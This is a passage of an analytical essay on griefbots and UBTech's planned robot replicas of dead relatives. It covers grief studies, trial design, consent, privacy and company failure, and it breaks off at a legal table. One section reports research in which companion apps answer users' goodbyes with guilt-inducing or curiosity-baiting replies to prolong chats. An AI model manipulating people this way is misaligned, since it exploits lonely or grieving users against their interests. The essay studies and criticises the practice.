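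Grief also tends to ease without a robot. *Trajectories of Prolonged Grief Disorder Severity after Loss during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2026) found that symptoms were low or falling in 74 per cent of people bereaved in the pandemic, mild and stable in 18 per cent, and high but falling in 8 per cent. A family given a robot soon after a funeral would probably be doing better a year later, whether or not the robot helped.

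Some indirect evidence suggests that a vivid copy could slow this recovery. *When memories keep grief alive* followed 275 bereaved adults through their first 18 months. When memories of the loss felt like reliving it, people later found it harder to accept the death. A replica might trigger such memories, but it might equally bring back everyday moments from years before, which the study did not examine.

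*Non-death loss and GenAI* (Manevich and Haber, 2026) reports a more direct finding by Daisuke Kawashima and colleagues. Bereaved people who wanted to keep a digital bond with the dead had more symptoms of prolonged grief about five months later. This is worrying, but the wish could be an early sign of severe grief rather than a cause of it, and the finding is about wanting a digital bond, not using a replica.

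### What people who use griefbots report

The best evidence about use comes from interviews. In an early study, *The "Conversation" about Loss*, Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten mourners, nine of them men, recruited mainly through Facebook and Reddit. Half had talked to a simulation of the person who died, and the others had used a chatbot in another role, usually as a friend. Li and Lan (2026), in *Remember You*, interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to a griefbot for between one month and two years. Seventeen of them used Doubao, an ordinary AI assistant that they had told to play the person who died.

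*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that observed people using a griefbot instead of asking them to recall using one. Sixteen volunteers each spent about 20 minutes chatting with each of two versions. One spoke as the dead person ("I love tulips"), and the other spoke about them ("Jenny's favorite flower was the tulip"). A researcher copied every message into ChatGPT, checked the answer and pasted it into the chat, so replies took 60 to 90 seconds.

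In all three studies, most people found comfort in talking to a griefbot. They could talk late at night and repeat themselves without worrying about wearing out their friends. One of Li and Lan's interviewees called her griefbot a crutch that could support her for a moment. The only woman in the study by Xygkou and colleagues valued the simulation of her father, but thought talking to friends and family did her more good.

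Many mourners wanted to resolve something the death had left unfinished. A man who had never been close to his father used the simulation for conversations they had not managed to have, and found it "strangely therapeutic". A woman in China felt guilty because she had once thought her suffering grandmother would be better off dead. When she told the griefbot, she felt forgiven, which clearly mattered to her even though she knew it was not real. A chatbot will produce words of forgiveness for almost anyone who asks, and Li and Lan did not measure how long the relief lasted.

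Most of the volunteers in Manning's study preferred the version that spoke as the dead person, and several addressed the other version as "grandma" or "grandpa" anyway. They cared more about tone than facts. According to *If you could chat with an AI ghost*, a release from CU Boulder, the researchers' university, one man nearly ended the session because the bot called him "champ", which his stepfather would never have said. Another volunteer found the first-person version almost too real, even though it was only text.

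### Invented memories

One of Li and Lan's interviewees showed an old photograph to a griefbot that imitated her grandmother. It answered that the day had been windy and that she had wrapped her scarf around her grandmother's neck. She could not remember this, and began to wonder whether she had forgotten it or the program had made it up.

This is another case of invented memories, but here the invention has become part of what the mourner remembers. People's memories change every time they go over them, with or without a chatbot, and a cousin can also misremember a windy day. But the cousin might have been there, while the griefbot had only the photograph and what the granddaughter had told it.

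Users also alter the personalities of the dead people they recreate. A woman who had corrected her griefbot when it did not sound like her father told Li and Lan that she was gradually forgetting how stern and stubborn he had been, because she did not want him to become like that. Another interviewee felt that her real memories of her grandmother had grown clearer. The same person could easily experience both effects if the program keeps repeating the pleasant stories she gave it and never mentions the rest.

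Some users of companion chatbots worry, unprompted by researchers, about how a replica might affect someone who is grieving. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), one user warns a bereaved person to be very careful, fearing that a bot could overwrite real memories. Another sees little difference between using a bot and talking at a grave, although a bot, unlike a grave, can supply new stories.

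### Dependence, and who is missing from the studies

All 16 people in Manning's study would use the technology again, according to CU Boulder, but almost all feared it would harm someone else in their family. A woman who had lost her grandmother thought her brother might become addicted to asking the same question because no answer would be enough. Her fear is not strong evidence about her brother, since people often think others are weaker than themselves, but unlike the researchers, she knows him.

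How long people use griefbots is less clear. Xygkou told Undark (2024) that most of her ten interviewees had used theirs briefly, as a transitional stage. Her team's figures only partly support this, because five of the ten had been using a chatbot for seven months or more. The three who simulated someone on Project December used it sparingly, for between 3 and 11 hours in all. A plugged-in U1 Pro could be on for more than 11 hours in a single day.

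It also matters whom these people had lost.

| Person who died | Xygkou and colleagues | Manning and colleagues | Li and Lan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandparent | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Parent or step-parent | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Partner | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Brother or sister | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Friend, colleague or other | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Son or daughter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 16 | 26 |

None of the 52 people had lost a child. Nearly half were remembering a grandparent, whose death most people expect to live through. Their comfort is very weak evidence of how a replica would affect a couple in their sixties who have lost their only son.

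The researchers also relied on volunteers, and people who had tried a griefbot and hated it had less reason to take part. None of the three teams compared users with similar mourners who had no griefbot, or tracked users' symptoms on a standard scale. Their results are good evidence that some mourners find these conversations comforting, but weak evidence about whether their grief eases any sooner.

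Larger surveys have mostly asked about demand. In *The digital afterlife*, Moriuchi, Hollebeek and colleagues showed 197 bereaved American adults a two-minute video of a mother meeting a virtual copy of her dead daughter, then asked whether they would use such technology. People who liked the idea wanted to use it, and a continuing bond with the dead increased interest more in the first seven or eight years after a loss than later. More than 70 per cent of the sample had lost someone within the past six years, so the finding about later years rests on fairly few people. In a second survey of 200 people, those who liked the technology were more likely to intend to use it if they also thought it ethical. Neither survey shows how using the technology would affect someone who is grieving.

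Lu and colleagues interviewed 25 members of the public in Guangdong, 23 of whom had been bereaved. The participants thought the same product could comfort people and could also make them dependent on it. One thought every encounter with a griefbot might psychologically harm someone who did not want it. In a shared home, such a person might encounter the robot every day.

### Conversations with the dead in therapy

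Grief therapists had patients imagine conversations with the dead long before griefbots existed. Robert Neimeyer, a psychologist who worked with Xygkou on the 2023 interviews, told Scientific American that he sometimes asks a patient to imagine the dead person sitting beside them, healed of whatever troubled that person in life, and then to imagine their conversation. The patient supplies both sides, and the conversation ends with the session.

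Some therapists now treat grieving patients by speaking to them through a deepfake video of the person who died. Psychotherapy Networker's *Is Deepfake Therapy Out of Control?* explains that therapist and patient stay in control and can return to an ordinary video call at any time. The method grew out of work by the psychiatrist Julian Leff, who built talking faces to help people with psychosis confront the voices they heard.

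A study is testing deepfakes on nine people with prolonged grief disorder, according to the abstract on the site Behaviorist Book Club. The deepfakes are part of imagery rescripting, a treatment in which the patient revisits a distressing memory of the loss and imagines it going differently. The patients start treatment at different times, so if each improves soon after starting, and not before, the improvement is unlikely to be a coincidence. The abstract gives no results.

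Even a good result in therapy would apply only partly to a U1. In therapy, a therapist decides what the image will say and can stop if the patient becomes distressed. *From virtual to real healing* (Pizzoli, Monzani and colleagues, 2021) considers the possible side effects and therapeutic uses of virtual meetings like the one in *Meeting You*. A replica at home would be used without a therapist in the room and without a planned ending.

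### Recordings of relatives for people with dementia

Researchers have been testing copies of absent relatives in nursing homes since the 1990s, under the name simulated presence therapy. In the original version, a daughter records her half of a telephone call about happy memories and leaves gaps for her mother to answer. The mother has dementia and soon forgets the call, so staff can play the same tape whenever she becomes agitated. Other versions use video.

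*The use of technology by seniors with neurocognitive disorders in long-term care* summarises a 2020 review by Iosief Abraha and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Abraha's team found only three trials worth including, with 144 residents between them, and drew no conclusion about whether the recordings improved behaviour or quality of life. The trials differed too much to combine. Within each trial, the effect on behaviour depended on how the researchers measured it. Two trials also tested music chosen for the resident, and the recordings were not clearly better than the music.

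Later work has not settled the question. *How Can We Improve Personal Care Interactions to Reduce Care Refusals*, a review of dementia care, includes a test of video recordings on a single resident, which it rates as low in rigour. *Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Managing Apathy in Older Adults with Neurocognitive Disorders* covers 15 trials of psychological and social approaches, including simulated presence, but apathy was not the main focus of most of them.

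The comparison with a U1 is loose. A resident with dementia may believe that her daughter is really on the line, while most widows would know that the robot is not their husband. The daughter is also alive, and she chose every word on the tape. Still, if a favourite song calms someone as well as a relative's voice does, then a widow's pleasure in a talking replica does not show that she needed one. Home videos and a regular visitor might have helped her as much.

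### People who are missing, or here but changed

Pauline Boss, an American family therapist, began studying what she called ambiguous loss in the 1970s, when she worked with the families of soldiers missing in Vietnam. In an ambiguous loss, a person is partly gone. A missing soldier is physically absent, but his family still thinks of him as one of them. A man with advanced dementia is still present, but his wife has lost much of the person she married. There is usually no funeral or agreed time to start mourning, and relatives often disagree about whether to mourn.

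Boss encourages families of missing people to live with two ideas at once, for instance that a missing son is probably dead and that he may still come back. She does not try to bring them to closure. A replica would make this harder, because somebody has to decide whether it talks as though he had come home or as though he had died. The first would contradict what the family can see, which is that he is still missing, and the second would present his death to his mother as a fact when the police have not told her he is dead.

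Manevich and Haber consider, as a thought experiment, a chatbot that imitates someone with dementia as they were before the illness. They know of no such product. They worry most that a wife might prefer the copy to the husband who still needs her company, a danger that does not arise when the person copied has died. They also cite a large review in which grief before a death was the strongest predictor of prolonged grief afterwards, so the people most tempted by such a copy may already be at high risk of it.

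Children who live apart from a working parent, the first group on UBTech's English list, face a milder kind of ambiguous loss because the parent is alive and can call. No study has tested whether a robot parent makes a child look forward to the next call or care less about it. Jack Manning, who led the study of 16 adults and lost a sister in childhood, called it "a very scary thought" that he might have had a chatbot of her at 11, alone at night. Either use would be an experiment on a child, though a robot that a parent switches on during a grandmother's visits differs from one that sits by the child's bed.

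### Companion robots and the 95 per cent claim

Researchers have run better trials of companion robots than of griefbots, but nearly all of those robots looked like animals. Marian Banks and colleagues (2008) compared weekly visits from a living dog with visits from Sony's robot dog AIBO in a trial with 38 nursing-home residents. Both groups became less lonely than residents who had no visits, and the two groups did not differ significantly. Hayley Robinson and colleagues (2013) found a similar benefit with Paro, a furry robot seal, among 40 residents in New Zealand.

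In the largest and most informative trial, Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) assigned 28 Australian care homes, with 415 residents who had dementia, to one of three conditions. Some residents had regular sessions with Paro, a robotic toy seal, some had the same seal switched off, and the rest had their usual care. Residents with Paro showed more pleasure and less agitation than those with usual care. The main difference between Paro and the switched-off seal was that residents looked at Paro and talked to it more. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from having something soft to hold.

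That result matters for the U1. If a motionless figure with a dead husband's face gave a widow most of the comfort that a talking one would, the conversation and its invented memories would add risk for little gain. But the figure might also horrify her, and none of these trials used a robot that resembled a person the resident had lost.

The best-known figure for a talking companion robot is much weaker evidence. Intuition Robotics makes ElliQ, a small table-top device with a moving head and a screen, and New York State's Office for the Aging has given it to hundreds of older people. The company and the agency have publicised a 95 per cent reduction in loneliness. The figure appears to come from a survey of users, with no comparison group. The proportion of people who feel less lonely also doesn't show how much their loneliness has fallen. If 95 of 100 users each improved by one point on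 a scale where the average score is 45, and the other five stayed the same, the average would fall by 0.95 points, or about 2 per cent.

Even if users did become less lonely, it would be hard to credit the robot. Agencies tend to offer such devices to people at a lonely time in their lives, and some would have felt better a few months later anyway. People who disliked the robot and sent it back may not have answered the survey. Users were also getting new attention from an agency. ElliQ may still help a good deal, but the 95 per cent figure doesn't measure how much.

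The closest large experiment on conversation itself used ChatGPT. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, then followed them for four weeks. Those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But the researchers could not assign people to use it heavily, so loneliness may have driven the use. A study that only counted the hours widows spent with their replicas would have the same problem.

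### How to test a replica

UBTech is unusually well placed to find out whether replicas help. It plans to give away 100, and more than 100 families would probably like one. If 300 suitable people applied, a lottery would be a fair way to choose among them. The 200 who missed out could then serve as a randomly selected comparison group, which every griefbot study so far has lacked.

The 100 winners would receive a replica. Another 100 people would get the same voice and language model on a phone, and the last 100 would get a well-made collection of their own photographs, videos and recordings. Everyone would receive the psychological support that UBTech has promised with its robots, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the robot from that of the counsellor. They could then measure what the body adds by comparing the robot with the phone, and what the simulation adds by comparing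 the phone with the photographs.

A hundred people in each group is enough to detect a moderate effect. The standard formula for comparing two groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here n is the number of people in each group and d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With 100 people per group, d is about 0.4. One common questionnaire for prolonged grief is scored from 10 to 50. If scores had a standard deviation of 8, the trial could detect a difference of about three points.

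A study of 100 owners could easily miss rare disasters. If the replica caused a severe crisis in one owner in 100 on average, there would be about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that nobody in the study had one. The researchers should therefore start with a handful of families, have clinicians who do not work for UBTech visit them often, and agree beforehand on what would make them stop. They should leave out children, anyone with suicidal thoughts and people whose loss is only weeks old.

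Clinicians who did not know which group a person was in would measure grief before the study began and again after three, six and twelve months. They would also record how much time each person spent with living friends and relatives, which is as important as sadness under the dual-process model. Other members of the household should answer the same questions, since a replica that comforts one person may distress another.

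Researchers could check for invented memories by asking participants to write down what they remember of ten family events, once before the replica arrives and again a year later. They would then compare any new details with the robot's records of its conversations. If a scarf appeared only in the second account and the robot had mentioned it first, the robot might be the source of that memory.

The analysis has to count everyone in the group the lottery assigned them to, even a widow who put the robot in a cupboard after two days. Leaving her out would make the replicas look better than they were. At the end of the year, willing owners could send the robot away for a month while the clinicians kept assessing them. This would help distinguish a widow who missed it a little and got on with her life from one who felt that her husband had died again.

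## What is owed to the person copied and to the family?

A replica could wrong the person it copies even if it comforted everyone who met it, and that person's full permission would not rule out a wrong to the family. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024) separate these interests by naming three roles in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*. The *data donor* is the person whose messages and recordings go into the simulation, with or without their agreement. The *data recipient* holds that material after the death, usually because the donor sent it to them. The *service interactant* is the intended user. A daughter who uploads her mother's texts and then chats with the result is both recipient and interactant. But a father can build a bot of himself for his children, who then have to deal with something they never chose.

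### Three invented companies

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska wrote three stories about fictional companies to show how these interests conflict. The stories can't show how often such conflicts happen, but they show where a better contract or setting would have helped. All three are about chatbots, and each would play out differently with a robot.

In the first scenario, 35-year-old Bianca misses her grandmother Laura, who died seven years earlier. She uploads Laura's texts and voice messages to the free version of an app called MaNana, which shows advertisements unless users pay €50 a month. She is impressed until one evening, while she is making carbonara from Laura's recipe, the bot advises her to order some from a delivery service. Bianca feels she has disrespected Laura's memory. She can delete her own account, but the company gives her no way to delete the bot.

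UBTech's donated replicas will also be free to the family, but someone will have to pay for the computing. The company has not announced any advertising, and it could rule it out now at no cost. If UBTech did introduce advertising, the robot's cameras could record what was on the stove, and a replica that reminded a widow to take her medicine could mention a brand. She would have trouble telling whether the brand came from her husband's messages or from a sponsor.

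In the second story, Anna is dying, and her son Sam is eight when she dies. She uploads her messages and videos to an app called Paren't and trains her own bot, correcting the stories it tells. After the funeral, Sam's father tells him he can chat with her online whenever he wants. When Sam talks about her in the past tense, the bot replies that "Mom will always be there for you", and later it starts to describe how they will meet in person. Anna consented about as fully as anyone could, but her consent did not protect Sam.

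A robot would make the promised meeting seem to have happened. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska cite the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who found that children treat interactive toys as "alive enough" to befriend. Sam would respond much more strongly to a warm figure with his mother's face than to a toy. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend that only adults have access to simulations of the dead.

In the last story, 67-year-old Henry secretly builds a bot of himself while in palliative care and names his adult children, Rebecca and Simon, as its users. Simon ignores the invitation and gets a barrage of reminders, some written by the bot. Rebecca finds the bot comforting at first, then exhausting, but feels guilty about stopping because her father wanted her to use it. They ask the company, Stay, to deactivate the bot, but Stay refuses because Henry prepaid for 20 years.

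If Henry had left his children a U1, they could have unplugged it, but they would then have had to store or dispose of it, which is harder than ignoring an email. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose *mutual consent*, meaning that the person copied agrees to the copy and the intended user agrees before any contact. A robot in a shared home also affects other people, such as a lodger or a visiting grandchild, so the intended user's consent isn't enough.

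### Can the dead be wronged?

Laura never heard the advertisement. The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because we no longer exist when it comes. If he was right, nothing can be bad for Laura now, and only Bianca has a complaint.

The usual reply starts from cases like that of a man whose friends mock him behind his back. They seem to wrong him even if he never finds out. In 1984, the philosophers Joel Feinberg and George Pitcher extended this idea to the dead, arguing that the victim is the person who held the interest while alive, not the corpse. While she was alive, Laura had an interest in not becoming a puppet for a delivery company, and the advertisement defeats it.

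This seems to require a later event to act backward in time and harm someone in the past. Pitcher answered with an example about the American presidency. If the world ended during the next president's term, today's president would have been the second-to-last, although nothing had travelled back in time to change him. The example shows that a later event can make something true of an earlier person, but not that this can be bad for the person. Philosophers still disagree about whether events we never experience can make our lives worse.

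Another argument doesn't depend on whether the dead can be harmed. A son who promises his dying father that he will burn the father's diaries, and then publishes them, has broken a promise whether or not this can harm his father. People also write more frankly when they expect that their letters won't be put to other uses. Even someone who agrees with Epicurus that the dead can't be harmed has reason to want a rule that protects this expectation.

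Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska base their own argument on dignity. They draw on Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi, who compare the data a person leaves behind to a corpse in a museum, which must be treated with respect and not used merely for profit. This explains why the carbonara advertisement was wrong even if Laura had no opinion about advertising. But dignity is vague, and a family could reasonably say that a loving copy honours the dead.

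Unlike a corpse, a replica also talks. Tomasz Hollanek told a Polish news agency that posthumous chatbots can speak in someone's name without their approval (Polskie Radio, 2025). This is probably the most serious complaint against replicas. If a widow asks her husband's replica whether to forgive his brother, the robot will give an answer that her husband never gave, and the brother may hear about it.

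### Is permission necessary, and is it enough?

Öhman and Floridi would forbid families to copy relatives who had not agreed to it. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska think a ban is unworkable, partly because companies would struggle to verify consent. They suggest that the company ask the family, while building the bot, whether the person ever talked about how they wanted to be remembered. That is a sensible compromise for an app with thousands of customers, but UBTech plans to make only 100 replicas this year and could easily interview two relatives separately about each one.

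But a strict rule would exclude nearly everybody, since very few people who have died left instructions about robots. Sparrow and Zhang (2025), in *(Re)animating the ancestors*, point out that nobody asks permission to put a dead relative's photograph on the mantelpiece. They suggest one possible reason, that the person presumably agreed to the photograph while alive, but families also display candid photographs that nobody agreed to. A better reason is that a photograph shows only what the camera recorded and doesn't give the person new opinions.

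If that is the important difference, the evidence of permission should be stronger the more the replica invents and the more people meet it. For a figure that plays old recordings in a widow's bedroom, it might be enough that nothing suggests her husband would have minded. A replica that talks freely to guests should need his clear agreement. If he is known to have refused, neither should be allowed.

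Sparrow and Zhang also ask whether an executor can consent on behalf of the dead. An executor may know the person's wishes well, but is often also the relative who wants the robot. A child who died at nine may have had no relevant wishes, in which case the parents would be deciding entirely for themselves.

Permission is not enough either, as the case of Anna and Henry shows. People also consent to particular uses, so a man who let a company clone his voice for bedtime stories has not agreed to a silicone body. Somebody also has to decide whether the copy should be accurate, flattering or whatever suits the family best, a question Sparrow and Zhang leave open. A woman who was proud of her temper might prefer no replica to a sweet-natured one.

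### When relatives disagree

If the family decided by majority vote whether to order a replica, three cousins could overrule a widow. Leaving the decision to the closest relative is simpler, but it would give no say to a son who lives in the same house. If every relative had a veto, an estranged brother who lives a thousand kilometres away and would never see the robot could stop her from having it.

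It would be fairer to give people a say over what affects them. Anyone who lives in the home should be able to keep the replica out, because they cannot avoid it. Relatives who live elsewhere should control their own letters from the dead person, just as each of the ten people who gave Eugenia Kuyda their messages from Roman Mazurenko could have refused. These relatives should also be able to attend a family wedding without meeting the robot.

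Waiting is also less risky than going ahead. Photographs and recordings will keep, so a family that declines now can still have a replica made later, but a mother cannot undo having seen her dead son's face on a machine. If close relatives disagree, they should usually wait. The exception is when an elderly parent wants the replica and may not live long enough to persuade the others.

### What descendants owe their ancestors

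In Chinese tradition, people have duties to their dead. For centuries, families have kept shrines where they light incense and offer food before tablets with their ancestors' names. Confucians regard this as part of filial piety, the love and respect that children owe their parents even after death. Sparrow and Zhang examine whether a digital copy would be a good way to carry out that duty.

They do not think a copy is disrespectful in itself. Painters once tried to capture the "true likeness" of the recently dead for use in the rites, and some shrines now have digital photographs. The objection that a devoted son needs no machine to prompt him could apply equally to a photograph or the shrine itself.

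In sacrifices of the Zhou dynasty, a descendant, often a grandson, embodied a dead ancestor by sitting in the ancestor's place and eating and drinking on the ancestor's behalf. But he held this role only during the ceremony.

Sparrow and Zhang worry most that a talking copy would reduce the effort of remembering. For Confucians, a ritual is valuable because of its effect on the person who performs it. A photograph prompts a son to call his father to mind, while a talking copy does much of the remembering for him. They also fear that copies of ancestors will come to seem like the other artificial characters people talk to. A grandfather's U1 replica could resemble other characters physically too, since it might have the same joints and gestures as thousands of Nixes.

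They are also concerned that an online shrine would give relatives less reason to travel and gather for ancestral rites. A robot replica that stays in one house would do better, since it would at least give the family somewhere to go.

The U1 fits less well with the idea of serving one's ancestors, because it is made to serve its owner. It is hard for a son to revere a replica of his father that never scolds him and that he can switch off.

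Daoist philosophers would probably have broader doubts. They see death as a natural change, like the turning of the seasons, and many consider Confucian ritual artificial. In the *Zhuangzi*, a gardener refuses a labour-saving device for drawing water because he thinks machines give people a "machine heart". Religious Daoists, who have their own rites for the dead and a long-standing interest in immortality, might be more sympathetic.

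Neither tradition offers much guidance to parents who have lost an only child. Children owe filial piety to their parents, and these parents have lost the person who would have tended their shrine after they died.

### Copying someone who can still refuse

UBTech should not make a robot copy of a mother who works in another city if she does not want one, however much her child misses her. The same applies to the former boyfriend whom a Super Brain customer wanted to simulate.

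A yes can be harder to interpret. A son in Shanghai may agree to a copy for his elderly parents because he feels guilty about visiting so rarely. UBTech should ask him in private and let him change his mind later. His parents might be attached to the robot by then, so they should all agree at the start on what would happen if he did, for instance that it would get a stock face and voice, and on what would happen if he died.

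A mother could question the copy of herself every month to keep it accurate. But she shouldn't simply read its conversations with her child, who may have confided in the robot precisely because she was away.

In UCR News' *Artificial intelligence is bringing the dead back to 'life'* (2021), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines that someone secretly replaces a grandmother in Seattle with a deepfake on video calls to her family in Dallas. He then considers a more radical possibility, that the family might stop caring which one they were talking to. A child with a robot copy of an absent mother would know that the real one was away, but might still become less interested in her mother's calls, which would be a loss for the mother too.

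UBTech could reduce this risk by letting the mother speak through the robot, as operators did with Hiroshi Ishiguro's android. The child would have a face to look at and would hear only the mother's own words. When she was busy, the robot could stay silent.

### How companion apps respond to goodbye

The company that makes a replica can influence what it says when its owner wants to stop talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers did this 200 times with each app and checked the replies to the farewell for emotional manipulation.

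| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The revised paper's headline figure of 37.4 per cent leaves out Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation; including it lowers the share to 31 per cent. *Dark Pattern Trap* (Tangermann) gives 43 per cent for the same study, while *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), an announcement of a talk about the research, gives "over one-third". The abstract describes the farewells as real, although software wrote them. The figures therefore describe how the apps behave in short test chats and may not match what regular users experience.

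The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included hinting at something the user would miss and implying that the companion would suffer.

To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a bot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who got a polite farewell sent an average of 0.23 more messages. People who were told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.6, about 16 times as many, although the figure in the paper's summary is "up to 14×". They stayed for 98 seconds, compared with 16 for the polite farewell. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people stayed, but enjoyment did not.

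Guilt made no measurable difference in De Freitas's study, but the participants had known the bot for only 15 minutes. A widow who heard "Please don't leave, I need you!" in her husband's voice might react very differently. De Freitas also reports that curiosity is less likely to draw people back when they perceive an intention to manipulate, and a widow may be slow to suspect manipulation from someone she trusted for 40 years.

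Copying a real person makes manipulation harder to identify. Many mothers say "You're leaving already?" when their children get up to go. If the phrase is in a mother's messages, an accurate replica will use it, even if nobody at UBTech wants to prolong the conversation. The company could show its good faith by disclosing whether it rewards its model for longer conversations, and by checking whether the replica pleads more often than the mother did. Giving every replica a short, friendly goodbye would be safer still, though less accurate.

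UBTech has less reason than most app makers to keep people talking, as long as it sells the U1 for a one-time price. 艾 is more suspicious and cites the Harvard figure as evidence that companies in this business deliberately deepen their users' dependence. That suspicion would be more reasonable if UBTech charged a subscription for the replica's memory or voice.

### A robot that listens without a wake word

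A smart speaker normally ignores what people say until it hears a wake word, but the U1 doesn't need one. UBTech told KrASIA that the robot can decide for itself when to step in, and that its memory system continuously records changes in the user's condition. The robot has to analyse what people around it are saying to determine when to speak. It also has cameras in its eyes and sensors in its chest, according to Deccan Chronicle.

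In its launch release, UBTECH promises that users will own their data. It says the robot protects this data by processing it locally first, depending as little as possible on the cloud, and using hardware safeguards that the user controls. KrASIA adds that users can view, export and delete their data at any time.

These are good promises, but they protect "users", and others in the home, such as a carer who takes a phone call in the kitchen, may not have agreed to anything. It is also unclear what deletion would cover. If UBTech trained a model on a mother's messages, deleting the messages would not remove what the model had learned from them. Her daughter would need to know whether the company would delete the model as well.

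UBTech does not appear to have published a privacy policy for the U1. UBTech's *AI Wukong Robot Privacy Policy*, for a different robot, says that voice data goes to Alibaba's cloud for speech recognition. Mozilla Foundation's *Ubtech Jimu Robot Kits* says reviewers spent hours looking for a privacy policy that covered the toy kits' app, which could use a phone's camera, microphone and location. UBTech's *Privacy Protection* now says the company assesses privacy risks throughout product design. These documents don't show how the U1 handles data, but they are a reason to ask for its privacy policy before accepting a free robot.

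A familiar face makes the privacy problem worse. Sparrow and Zhang note that people may forget a system is collecting information because the ancestor it imitates would have respected their privacy. A man who would never discuss his debts near a smart speaker might tell a robot replica of his late father about them.

The family may not know which company to ask. The robot maker, model developer, cloud provider and parts suppliers are often separate companies, according to *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（五）* (陈, 原 and 李, 2026), a guide for businesses from the Chinese law firm Han Kun. The guide advises businesses to find out who decides how data will be used and who can update or stop the robot remotely.

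### When the maker fails

Embodied, an American start-up, sold Moxie, a small companion robot for children. In late 2024 its lead investor withdrew from a funding round and the company ran out of money. Gizmodo's *Moxie's $799 Robot Companion for Children Is Going to Die* reports that most buyers were unlikely to get a refund. In its *Closing FAQs*, Embodied told parents that Moxie would not work without the company's servers, which would probably shut down within days, and that there would be no support staff. The FAQs included a letter to help parents explain this to their children.

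Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* then offered free software that let owners run the robot from their own homes, provided they updated it before the servers closed at the end of January 2025. This was much better than nothing, but a grieving 75-year-old might well miss the deadline or be unable to install the software.

Robots can also lose support when their makers are financially healthy. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* reports that Amazon dropped its Astro robot, refunded the $2,349.99 price and gave customers a $300 credit. A refund would be little consolation to a family losing a replica. UBTech is much larger than Embodied, but 艾 reports that it lost 789 million yuan in 2025 on revenue of about 2 billion yuan. The company could end an unprofitable product without going bankrupt.

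If the U1's remote model were shut down and somebody connected the robot to a different model, the robot might keep the husband's face and voice but answer quite differently. The family could see this as a repair or as a stranger in his body. UBTech could reduce this risk by giving each family a copy of the voice, the memories and the instructions that shape the character, in a format other software could use.

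UBTech could also set money aside to keep the replicas running. Suppose a replica gives 50 replies a day, and the model reads 5,000 tokens for each reply at one dollar per million tokens. Each replica would cost 25 cents a day, or about $91 a year. Running 100 replicas for ten years would cost around $91,000, less than 4 per cent of the list price of 100 U1 Pros. Speech and maintenance would add to this, but the sum is small for a company that has promised long-term companionship.

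A failing company may also sell its users' data. Character.AI, which hosts chatbots that play characters and celebrities, was looking for a buyer or new investors in 2025 at a valuation above $1 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. A buyer would have acquired its app and website.

If a replica company's data were sold in bankruptcy, the buyer could acquire a dead man's face and voice, along with everything his widow had told the replica. *The New Distressed Asset*, a guide to AI company bankruptcies by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that when companies collected user data, they almost certainly did not mention that it might be used to train a competitor's language model. In *23ANDME HOLDING CO., et al* (2025), a ruling on the bankruptcy sale of the genetic testing company 23andMe, an American court considered an ombudsman's recommendation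 on protections for deceased customers. UBTech could avoid much of the problem by leaving the only full copy of the data with the family.

### Retiring a replica

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want companies to plan how a simulation will end before they sell it. They propose that the company retire a bot when the person who supplied the data asks, and automatically after a long period without use. They cite Google, which deletes accounts after at least two years of inactivity. They also want users to be able to stop using a bot in a way that feels meaningful, and cite Katie Gach and Jed Brubaker's proposal that communities delete a dead person's profile as a ritual.

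Automatically retiring an unused replica makes more sense for a chatbot than for a robot. A widow might leave her husband's replica switched off in his chair for three years and still value it, much as she would a portrait. If UBTech disabled it remotely, she might feel that she had lost him again. The company should ask the owner before disabling a replica, and send someone to visit if there is no reply.

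A family could also retire a replica in stages. They might first stop it from starting conversations, then turn off conversation entirely but keep the recordings of the person's real voice. Later they could give up the replica's face, and the company could delete the model and confirm the deletion in writing. The first two stages would be reversible, so a family that was unsure could stop there.

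Someone would have to decide whether the replica says goodbye. The robot in Etsuko Ichihara's Digital Shaman Project says goodbye on the 49th day after the death, and some families would want that. But the words would come from the software, and a farewell that moved a widow to tears might also persuade her to keep the robot. She could avoid this by switching off its speech beforehand and saying goodbye herself.

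UBTech should also ask who will take charge of the replica when its owner dies. Many of the intended recipients are old, and a robot might outlast a widow of 80. Her children would then inherit a talking copy of their father they may never have wanted, along with everything their mother had told it.

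## What does the law allow?

China, where UBTech sells the U1, has no law specifically about robot replicas. It also has no general AI law, according to *AI换脸拟声、AI复活逝者，最高法划红线了！* (2026), a People's Daily commentary on new guidance for judges. Courts and regulators instead apply older laws on personality rights and personal data, and newer rules for particular kinds of AI service.

| Rules | Main subject | Status in early December 2026 |
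|---|---|---|
| Civil Code | Name, likeness, voice and reputation, including those of the dead | In force since January 2021 |
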